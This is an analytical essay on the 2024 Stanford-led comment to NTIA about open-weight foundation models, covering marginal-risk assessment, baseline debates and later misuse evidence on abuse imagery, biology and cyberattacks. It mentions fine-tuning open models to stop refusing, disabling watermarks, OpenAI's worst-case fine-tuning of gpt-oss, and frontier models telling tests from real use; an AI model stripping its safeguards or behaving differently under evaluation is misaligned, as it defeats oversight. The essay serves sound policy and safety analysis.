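# The Stanford-led comment to NTIA on open foundation model weights (March 2024)

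## What NTIA asked and what the comment answered

The Stanford-led comment on open foundation models is a six-page letter that 21 researchers sent to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, on March 27, 2024. It is about AI models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. The signatories asked NTIA to judge these models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technologies such as search engines and beyond closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's website or programming interface. They also wanted the government to have substantial evidence before it placed substantive requirements on developers.

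Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) hosts the comment, but the comment is not an institutional position. The signatories state in a footnote that they write in their personal capacities. Stanford HAI's introductory page, *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024), credits "Researchers from Stanford HAI", but many of the signatories worked elsewhere, for instance at Princeton, MIT or the Australian National University. A few worked for organizations with a stake in openness: Stella Biderman at EleutherAI, which releases its models openly, and Stefano Maffulli at the Open Source Initiative, which decides which licenses count as open source.

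Sixteen of the comment's 21 signatories had also co-written the research paper it is based on, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), dated one month earlier. That paper also had co-authors from Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, none of whom signed the comment.

### Why nobody can recall an open model

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that developers can adapt to many uses. It is open if its developer posts the weights for download, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private and restricts use through a license. Kapoor and colleagues call all other foundation models closed, and admit that this two-way split is reductive.

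*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), an issue brief by ten people, nine of whom later signed the comment, describes the finer steps between fully closed and fully open models. In 2023, Google DeepMind gave outsiders no access to its model Flamingo. OpenAI let customers query GPT-4 through a programming interface, and let them both query and fine-tune GPT-3.5 (train it further on their own data). Meta released the weights of Llama 2. EleutherAI released the weights, data and code for GPT-NeoX, with no restrictions on use.

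The policy debate is mainly about what happens after someone downloads a model's weights. The developer of a closed model can see how people use it, and can block an abusive user or withdraw the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own machine, where the developer can't see how it is used. The developer can ask hosting sites to stop further downloads, but existing copies keep working and their owners can share them through peer-to-peer networks. License terms do little to prevent misuse because malicious users can ignore them. Users can also fine-tune an open model until it stops refusing harmful requests.

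Developers' control over closed models is also imperfect. Bommasani and colleagues point out that these models' safeguards are not robust enough to withstand adversarial attacks. Still, a developer that discovers a problem can address it in a closed model people are already using, which is mostly impossible with an open model.

### What NTIA wanted to know

NTIA's question came from *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.6 required the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NTIA, to consult the public and report back on "dual-use foundation models for which the model weights are widely available". The order is now defunct, according to the policy database AGORA.

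The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally through self-supervision (training in which the data itself supplies the right answers), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

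The signatories found the best evidence of harm for image generators, but many of these run on a phone or laptop and are probably too small to count as dual-use foundation models under the executive order. NTIA invited discussion of models beyond its formal scope, but it used "open foundation model" only for dual-use models. The signatories used the term for any foundation model with widely available weights.

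NTIA published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), in the Federal Register on February 26 with a 30-day deadline. The signatories' response is dated the day of the deadline.

NTIA had already asked for the comparison with closed models that the signatories made in their comment. In question 2, it asked how the risks of widely available weights "compare to the risks associated with non-public model weights". It also asked how security threats compare to "those associated with closed models", and in the next item it asked for a comparison with "other types of software systems and information resources". Question 3 concerned the benefits of open weights "as compared to fully closed models". The request therefore contained both parts of the baseline against which the signatories measure added risk, though it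 did not use the phrase "marginal risk". That phrase is central to the 2023 brief, which NTIA cited, but only on transparency and degrees of openness. It is plausible but unproven that the brief influenced NTIA's questions.

The signatories added their own view of what should follow from the comparison, which is that the government has no good basis for singling out open models without evidence of marginal risk. They left much of NTIA's questionnaire unanswered, including how long open models take to match closed ones, what hosting services such as Hugging Face should do, and whether the amount of computation used to train a model is a useful threshold for rules. It is a pity that they skipped the question of how long open models take to catch up, because that delay determines the closed baseline against which a new open model is compared. Mozilla, an advocate of openness, puts the delay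 at about four months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

### Evidence first, and measures downstream

The comment has 13 numbered paragraphs, beginning with an introduction. In paragraphs 2 to 4, the signatories ask NTIA to foreground marginal risk in its report. They want NTIA to direct government agencies to carry out marginal risk assessments, fund research on them, and build them into government procurement. They offer the companion paper's framework for this purpose. They report that the studies they reviewed gave no persuasive evidence of marginal risk in six of seven areas of misuse, the exception being child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Their own preliminary assessment also found considerable marginal risk for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of a person made or shared without their consent.

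The signatories conclude that NTIA has too little evidence for a decisive recommendation. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and argue that anyone who claims open models pose unique risks must show how these models differ from search engines, Wikipedia, open-source software and closed models. For misuse other than child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, they accept that people have reason to worry, but want any "substantive requirements" on developers to rest on "substantial empirical evidence". They don't define "substantive" or "substantial", so a reader can't tell what finding would change their answer.

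CSAM and NCII seem to meet the signatories' standard, or come close. In paragraph 5, however, the signatories turn to downstream interventions rather than proposing measures for developers. These interventions, such as a platform's duty to remove abusive images, apply after a model's release, where people carry out or spread the harm. "The best choke points here may lie downstream of model weights," they write. They recommend hardening the targets of attacks and tracing how people use models, which would also help against the misuse of closed models.

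On NCII, Kapoor and colleagues argue that a rule about future releases would not remove the image generators already on people's machines, whereas platforms can still take down the images and the models tailored to produce them. This is a good argument against relying on release rules alone, but a weaker one for exempting future, better image generators from any requirement, and the signatories hedge with "may".

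In paragraph 6, the signatories ask government agencies to fund research on the risks of both open and closed models. They also ask policymakers to consider requiring developers to disclose information to the government and the public, so they do not treat every obligation as a threat to openness.

### The case for openness

Paragraphs 7 to 12, nearly half the comment, are about benefits that the signatories believe closed models cannot provide.

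Some of the benefits are commercial. A hospital or bank that downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it on confidential records without sending them to an outside company. Developers can also adapt a model to other languages, and the signatories cite Typhoon, a set of Thai language models, as an example. Kapoor and colleagues mention a drawback the comment leaves out, which is that developers of open models generally don't receive the user feedback and interaction logs that closed developers use to improve their products.

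The scientific benefits are clearer. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of work on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), security and safety. A downloaded copy also lets other scientists repeat an experiment, whereas closed developers regularly retire the models that experiments relied on. Some studies also need a model without safety filters. Joon Sung Park and colleagues, for example, simulated human behavior, including toxic speech that most closed models would have suppressed.

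The signatories concede that weights alone are not enough for some safety research. Researchers have to compare a model with its training data to find out whether it amplifies the data's biases, and open developers seldom release that data. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

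One of the two parts of the economic argument concerns algorithmic monoculture, in which many products depend on the same model and a single flaw can affect all of them. Kapoor and colleagues compare it to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that created massive security risks because so many computers relied on processors from Intel and ARM. Open weights help because developers can change how their copy of a model behaves. But the signatories note that most downstream products rely on a few open models, which limits the variety.

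The comment also addresses competition. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices (3.3 million hours of processor time at $1.80 an hour). A small company that downloads the models avoids that cost and can compete in the market for applications. It still needs chips to run them, and the signatories think open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among suppliers of computing and specialized hardware.

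Most of this is reasoning about what open weights make possible, with little measurement of their actual effects. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, describing both the benefits and the risks as theoretical and in need of empirical validation. Yet the signatories demand substantial evidence only for the risks. They could defend this difference, for instance by arguing that restrictions would take away things people already use, but the comment does not.

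The signatories give a figure for only one benefit, transparency. They took it from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which uses 100 indicators to score how much AI companies disclose. In the first edition, from October 2023, open developers were ahead on nine of 13 major dimensions, and Bommasani and colleagues put their average lead at 20 percentage points. Only three of the ten companies in that edition had open flagship models, so the lead was based on very few cases.

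The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies and found an average of about 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the team kept only nine indicators unchanged and fewer companies submitted reports. Open developers still score higher on average than closed ones, by roughly 50 points to 35 when calculated from the published scores. But that lead comes from IBM and AI21 Labs, which average 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, average 30, below the closed group. Among the six companies covered every year, Meta fell from first place in 2023 to last in 2025.

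The detailed scores suggest that openness brings more disclosure about the model itself, but not necessarily about its risks. On basic information such as model size and architecture, all five open developers earned at least 75% of the points, while six of the eight closed developers earned none. On risks, Alibaba earned nothing and DeepSeek and Meta earned 20% each, while the closed developers Anthropic and OpenAI earned 60% each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), by four members of the index team, three of them signatories of the comment, cautions against assuming that open weights bring wider transparency. The signatories had attached much the same caveat to their figure in 2024, and the figure has held up less well than the caveat.

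### How far the signatories oppose restrictions

Paragraph 13 concerns rules that burden open developers more than closed ones, even when the rules don't distinguish between them. Most policy proposals don't mention open models but may still affect open and closed models unevenly, according to *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (2024), a later version of the brief in the journal *Science*.

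Liability is the main example. Suppose a law makes developers liable for whatever people generate with their models, or with modified versions of them. An open developer would face a risk it cannot easily control, because any user can retrain the model to produce illegal content, and the developer cannot watch for abuse or cut off the abuser as a closed developer can. The signatories warn that such proposals could discourage open development and concentrate economic power in a few closed companies. A critic would reply that the open developer chose to give up control, and that liability exists to make people weigh such choices. The signatories don't address this objection, and they name no developer that withheld a model for fear of lawsuits.

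The Stanford-led comment opposes restrictions more firmly in some paragraphs than in others. The last sentence of its argument says that regulation should broaden access to safe models, "not restrict access to open ones", without making this conditional on evidence. Paragraph 2 is more careful and treats whether regulations should single out open models as an open question that a comparison of risks should help to settle.

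The comment is best read as supporting a strong presumption against restricting open models, which evidence could in principle overturn. The signatories never describe what such a restriction might look like. In July 2024, NTIA also found the evidence of marginal risk insufficient, but it expressly kept the option of restricting certain future classes of model weights.

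## The marginal-risk test and the objections to it

The signatories measure marginal risk "relative to closed foundation models or preexisting technologies like search engines". These two comparisons can give quite different answers, and the signatories don't choose between them. Kapoor and colleagues also allow other reference points, including hypothetical ones.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be compared with those of existing alternatives. Under its definition, marginal risk can be negative, since releasing a model may also decrease a risk. Several critics of the test accept that such comparisons are useful but object to particular baselines, or to what companies and governments conclude from a small difference.

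### The steps of an assessment

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework from threat modeling, a method in computer security for working out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat. The assessor names the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out and who that might be, since a lone hacker and a state have very different resources.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Criminals sent fraudulent emails long before they could download a language model.
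3. Describe the existing defenses, again without open models. These include technical measures such as spam filters, and laws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia only duplicates a risk, and an email filter may catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. The assessor is looking for cases where the model makes something new possible or where existing defenses can't cope.
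5. Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk. Defenders can improve their tools, sometimes with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or attackers will adapt.

The comment lists only five parts. It merges steps 2 and 3 into "background conditions" and renames step 5 "resilience to marginal risk". The substance is the same, but the six-step version is a little easier to apply because it keeps steps 2 and 3 separate, and a threat can be very common and still do little damage where defenses are good.

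Kapoor and colleagues don't claim that these steps settle whether to release a model. They acknowledge that the framework offers no way to weigh benefits against marginal risk and covers only known kinds of misuse.

### An invented example

Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of fraud 1,000 times. In this invented example, 40 attempts succeed with a search engine, 50 with a closed model, and 65 with a new open model. The open model adds 25 successful frauds if the baseline is the search engine, and 15 if it is the closed model. A regulator who had decided to act at 20 additional frauds would therefore act only if the baseline were the search engine.

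If banks respond by phoning customers before large transfers, and this stops 10 of the 65 frauds, the added harm falls to 15 or 5 frauds. Step 5 is meant to account for this kind of adaptation, but a count of frauds leaves out what the banks pay for the calls. If the calls also stop some of the frauds that criminals commit with older tools, the baseline falls too, and the added harm falls by less.

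The example holds the number of attempts fixed, which may be unrealistic. If a free model makes fraud cheaper to attempt, criminals might make 2,000 attempts, of which 130 would succeed at the same success rate. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this in step 6, noting that falling costs would affect how far misuse can scale. An experiment that measures only success per attempt would not detect the increase in attempts.

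### A baseline that rises with every release

The example can start again from 65 successful frauds, with five more open models appearing one after another and each adding 5. The regulator compares each model with the best one already available and objects only if it adds more than 10, so all five pass. Successful frauds have then risen from 65 to 90, an increase of 25 that the regulator would have refused from a single release. With the baseline fixed at 65, the third model would have failed, because it brings the total increase to 15.

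*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper, describes this problem in developers' safety policies. A "pre-AI" baseline assumes a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so each new model can look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. The paper's review found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

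The signatories are open to the same criticism because they set no date for their baseline and don't settle whether earlier open models count as existing technology. Even if those models don't count, the baseline rises as closed models improve. Open releases make the problem worse because nobody can withdraw them, whereas a developer can withdraw a dangerous closed model and lower the baseline again.

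The obvious remedy is to hold the baseline fixed, which the companion paper's framework permits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does this for one threshold, which concerns AI that could replace the scarce experts a team would "otherwise" need to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. A footnote gives an example of what "otherwise" means: a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

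The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, warns that a fixed baseline could handicap a developer whose rivals carry on with weaker safeguards, although it also warns that a moving baseline invites "risk creep". The signatories should have asked NTIA for both baselines, because a government needs them for different purposes. In the example, the moving baseline shows a regulator deciding on the fifth model that blocking it would prevent only 5 frauds, since criminals could still use the fourth. The regulator needs the fixed baseline to judge whether fraud has become too high overall.

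Several companies use a moving baseline in their own safety frameworks. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

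OpenAI's version dates from April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks in May of that year.

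Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make such judgments reliably, since they know little about their rivals' safeguards. Even an accurate comparison may mislead. If one dangerous model is already available, a second adds no misuse risk only if criminals know about the first, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. By the same reasoning, a famous company's open model may do more harm than an obscure one of equal ability because more people have heard of it.

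Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026. By its own account, it had previously committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did, though Williams and colleagues note that the earlier policy already had an exception for cases where rivals lacked equivalent safeguards. Anthropic now says it cannot follow its industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the honesty about constraints but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

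The signatories aren't responsible for these policies. They wanted government agencies to do the comparing, which is better than letting a company choose the baseline for its own product, as OpenAI did when it released its open model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI's researchers gave extra weight to the comparison with existing models because nobody can intervene meaningfully after an open release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes this approach as a moving target without external oversight. It also reports that within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

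### Evidence that comes after release

An open release has no "undo" function, as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) puts it. A government that waits for proof of harm may therefore get it only after people have copied the model. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that a good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and they argue that this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings.

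The best reply is that evidence can include more than observed harm. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also treat prediction, modeling, simulations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as evidence. Six of the comment's signatories contributed to that report. In the fraud example, a developer could give volunteers the different tools before releasing the model and count how often a simulated fraud succeeds with each.

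This reply is convincing for threats that researchers can test in advance, but the signatories didn't make it clearly in 2024. They never said whether a laboratory test would count as "substantial empirical evidence". When Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to the automated search for software flaws, they based step 4 partly on knowing of no malicious users who had succeeded with an open model. That evidence depends on observing whether harm has occurred, which isn't possible before a model is released.

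Testing before release also has limits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. It proposes defining triggers for a new evaluation. Re-evaluation would help governments prepare defenses and judge the next release, but it would not recall weights already released.

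### Who has to produce the evidence

The signatories put the burden of proof on those who claim that open models pose special risks, which matters a lot where evidence is thin. Six of them made a more general version of this argument in a 2024 statement by 17 researchers, hosted by Stanford RegLab. The researchers write that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard.

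Casper and colleagues criticize that statement by name. They argue that the available evidence is biased because companies disclose selectively, some harms are much harder to measure than others, and many of the researchers have financial ties to the technology industry. They say a high standard of proof therefore leads governments to neglect harms nobody has studied. They also object that five of the statement's 17 authors had not disclosed ties to for-profit companies. One of the five, Percy Liang, also signed the comment to NTIA. The objection about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the statement's argument is wrong.

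More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, much as a food regulator might ban an ingredient. Process regulation limits how developers go about it, much as a food regulator might require nutrition facts on the package. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to introduce process rules, because requiring developers to register models, assess their risks or report incidents would produce the missing evidence.

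The two sides are closer than this dispute suggests. The signatories demanded evidence only for substantive requirements and were open to disclosure rules. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2025), which the same six signatories helped write, argues that policy must also help to generate evidence, and that disagreement among experts can be a reason to speed this up.

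They would probably still disagree about restrictions on release, and about some process rules that affect open developers more. One of the 15 measures Casper and colleagues propose would require developers to monitor how people use a frontier model and report on it periodically. A closed developer could do much of this from its logs, but an open developer might find it impossible.

### Equal capability, unequal control

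If an open model and a closed model each help 50 of 1,000 frauds succeed on the day they are released, the open model's marginal risk relative to the closed one is zero. Over the following months, the closed model's developer might notice the frauds and block the accounts responsible, reducing successes to 42, while criminals fine-tune the open model and raise its successes to 55. The open model's marginal risk would then be 13 more successful frauds per 1,000.

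These numbers are invented too, but a gap like this is likely because developers have so little control over models after release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing open-weight AI, also emphasizes this problem. Comparing capabilities on release day would not reveal the gap.

Kapoor and colleagues reasonably answer that the assessor must examine the closed model's actual defenses and not assume that they work. Users can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too, if the developer lets them fine-tune it. Misuse can also be hard to recognize, since a person searching a program for flaws may be trying to attack it or to fix it. Some monitoring of open models is possible when people run them through a hosting company.

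So the framework can accommodate the objection, but people who apply it may still compare only capabilities. OpenAI's researchers defined the added harm from gpt-oss as a change in malicious capabilities, and left safeguards to a later stage of the company's decision. This definition is defensible when the baseline is another open model, which its developer can't control either, but when the baseline is a closed model, it leaves out the main difference, which is the developer's control over the model.

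### A small addition to a large risk

*marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, makes the bluntest criticism. It gives the example of a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance of a pandemic every month, and argues that this would not be acceptable just because another laboratory was equally careless. It also warns that if ten companies each add 1% to a risk in a month, the total rises by 10%.

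A commenter objected that the post overstated how much each extra developer adds. In the commenter's simple model, each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of doing so. The probability of catastrophe is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or about 89.3%. With two developers it is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9, or 86.4%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The commenter is right about the size of the addition, but the calculation supports the post's main complaint, because the third developer could truthfully report a low marginal risk even though catastrophe is about 89% likely. Kapoor and colleagues exclude AI takeover from their analysis, but the same arithmetic can apply to any harm that several developers could each cause.

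Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who became ill after being exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold all five operators liable anyway.

Marginal risk does measure what a government would gain by restricting a particular model. If the total risk is too high, restricting one more model may achieve little, and a measure that works against every source of the harm, such as the banks' phone calls, may be better. This is why the signatories favor downstream interventions. Their argument works well for fraud, where banks can learn from each attempt, but is much weaker for a biological weapon, where a single success could be catastrophic.

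Anthropic's current policy partly addresses this problem. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add relatively little to the risk from other developers' models. If it relies heavily on a marginal-risk argument to decide to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. A government could likewise require any assessment of an open model to state the total risk alongside the added risk.

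## What studies of misuse showed in 2024 and since

The comment reports that studies gave no persuasive evidence of marginal risk in six of seven areas. This finding is based on one study per area, seven in total, although the wording suggests several for each.

### One study for each kind of misuse

Kapoor and colleagues describe their method in an appendix. For each area of misuse, they chose a past study that analyzed it and discussed openness, whether or not the study compared open models with anything else. They then marked whether the study covered each of the six steps in their framework clearly, partly or not at all.

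The studies of spear-phishing (fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient), cybersecurity, disinformation and biosecurity got the lowest mark for evidence of marginal risk. The studies of voice cloning and non-consensual intimate imagery got a partial mark, and only the study of child sexual abuse material got the top mark.

The studies fell short for different reasons. Hazell's 2023 study of spear-phishing didn't examine whether model-written emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. Musser's 2023 study showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of spreading it through fake accounts that have to evade moderation, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably the larger expense. The biosecurity study, by Gopal and colleagues, didn't compare its results with what is already on the internet. For cybersecurity, the reviewers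 used *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a general paper on release decisions that discusses malware only in broad terms. The voice-cloning study dates from 2019, four years before Llama 2, which was too early to settle the question.

A review like this can show that particular papers leave the question open, but not that the added risk is small, because a missing comparison is compatible with any answer. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that an incomplete assessment doesn't mean a study is flawed, only that it doesn't demonstrate added risk on its own. The signatories don't call the risk low in all six areas either. But they do conclude that the available evidence as a whole is limited. Seven papers can't establish that unless they were the strongest ones, which Kapoor and colleagues don't claim.

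### Intimate images and child abuse material

The signatories call the marginal risk of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), one of the six areas, "considerable", even though the paper assessed in that area got only a partial mark. The mark rates the paper's analysis, not the size of the risk. The paper, a 2023 report by Lakatos, showed that sites offering such images had tens of millions of unique visitors, and it linked their growth to open models, but it didn't compare open models with closed ones or with Photoshop.

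Kapoor and colleagues then compared open models with older tools for making sexualized images. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women with older face-swapping techniques. Open models also let people fine-tune a generator on one particular person, after which it took no special skill to use. Users can easily get around the safeguards on open models, while developers of closed models can at least enforce theirs. Kapoor and colleagues relied on reported incidents and this reasoning, and did not estimate how many additional images resulted from open models.

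On CSAM, the signatories relied on *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual exploitation. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the report analyzed forums for sharing CSAM and found that less than 1% of the material was photorealistic and computer-generated. Most of the computer-generated material came from the Stable Diffusion family of open models.

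Thiel and colleagues also explained how these models add to existing harm. Offenders can create new images of children who have already been abused, and can claim that real photographs are synthetic. Moderators and police have to sort through more material to find children who need help. The report also found that users had disabled defenses such as watermarks.

The signatories call this a "complete analysis" because it covered all the steps of their framework. But it had no control group, and the share it found was tiny. Kapoor and colleagues use the 1% figure to describe the risk without open models, although Stable Diffusion had been available for ten months when the report came out. So for CSAM the signatories accepted observation and a convincing account of how the harm works, without a measurement of the difference open models made. That seems to me the right standard for this kind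 of harm, but it is lower than "substantial empirical evidence" suggests.

In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory warned in its summary, *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation*, that the problem would probably get worse, and it has. The best recent figures are in *Harm without limits* (2026) by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organization with legal permission to view child sexual abuse material in order to get it removed. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. They identified 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 the year before, and placed 65% of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos they saw.

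These totals don't separate open models from closed ones, but the foundation's other observations help compare them. It calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for offenders. On one dark web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models, some of which could reproduce the likenesses of known victims. They also saw offenders warn each other against cloud-based services, where a company might trace them, and some forums banned members who used such services. This is unusually direct evidence that open models carry marginal risk relative to closed ones, because offenders chose between the two and gave the developer's lack of control as their reason.

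Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, likewise describe the arrival of open image generators in 2021 and 2022 as a "significant step-change" that widened misuse. Portnoff also co-wrote the 2023 report, so this confirmation is not fully independent.

AI-generated material is still a small part of what the Internet Watch Foundation handles, but the true amount is probably much larger than the foundation's counts, since offenders can keep custom models offline or share them over encrypted networks. The case for the signatories' exception for CSAM is stronger than it was in 2024.

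The harm from NCII is well documented, but the later evidence is less clear about how much of it depends on open weights. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a 2024 crisis in South Korea, in which Telegram networks spread thousands of sexual deepfakes of people in the military and at more than 200 schools and universities, but it doesn't identify the models used. In the United States, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* drew on interviews with 52 people and documents from four school districts, but couldn't establish how common it is for students to use "nudify" apps on pictures of classmates. The signatories themselves noted that some cases involved closed models.

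### Biological weapons

Kapoor and colleagues cite some evidence that the risk was low for biology. Two 2024 studies, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, found that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. Kapoor and colleagues add that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack.

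Those studies tested the models available at the time. By August 2025, OpenAI was treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which OpenAI defines as being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The comparison with the internet is therefore no longer reassuring for the best closed models, and the question is how close open models have come to them.

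*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tested its own open model, gpt-oss, for misuse before releasing it. The researchers acted as an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first trained the model to refuse almost no unsafe requests, which did not reduce its general ability. They then trained it to do as well as possible on biology, with access to a web browser.

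The researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, that didn't refuse requests. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, with web browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model didn't reach High.

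This is much better evidence than anything the signatories had in 2024, but it has weaknesses. The researchers may have overstated what gpt-oss adds, because they gave the extra training to gpt-oss and not to the rival open models. They may also have understated it, since a more inventive attacker might get more out of the model. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in making a weapon, and high scores on them don't show what a novice could do in a laboratory. The researchers also warn that a rising baseline could hide a gradual climb to High.

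Open models have since improved a great deal. In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open model at the time, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a closed model that OpenAI released in December 2025, five months after ChatGPT Agent.

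In biology, CAISI tested only GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the US models did, but the testers didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so the results don't prove that GLM-5.2 could help a novice build a weapon. The signatories' view that the evidence on biology is incomplete is still defensible. But the 2024 finding that models add little to what people can already find on the internet is too old to support any conclusion about open models in 2026.

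### Attacks on computer systems

The other preliminary assessment by Kapoor and colleagues covered automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software. They judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. Language models were also helping defenders, for instance by extending the reach of OSS-Fuzz, a popular bug-finding tool. To illustrate how similar open and closed models were, the researchers gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same piece of code with a known flaw, and both spotted it.

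The assessment left out malware, which Kapoor and colleagues said needed its own analysis, and assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defense.

OpenAI's tests still showed little sign of such a change as late as August 2025. Its researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges, then tested it on five simulated computer networks. Without hints, neither it nor o3 completed any of them.

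Government tests in 2026 gave very different results. In July, shortly before the planned release of the weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested it on AISI's "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a model must complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network.

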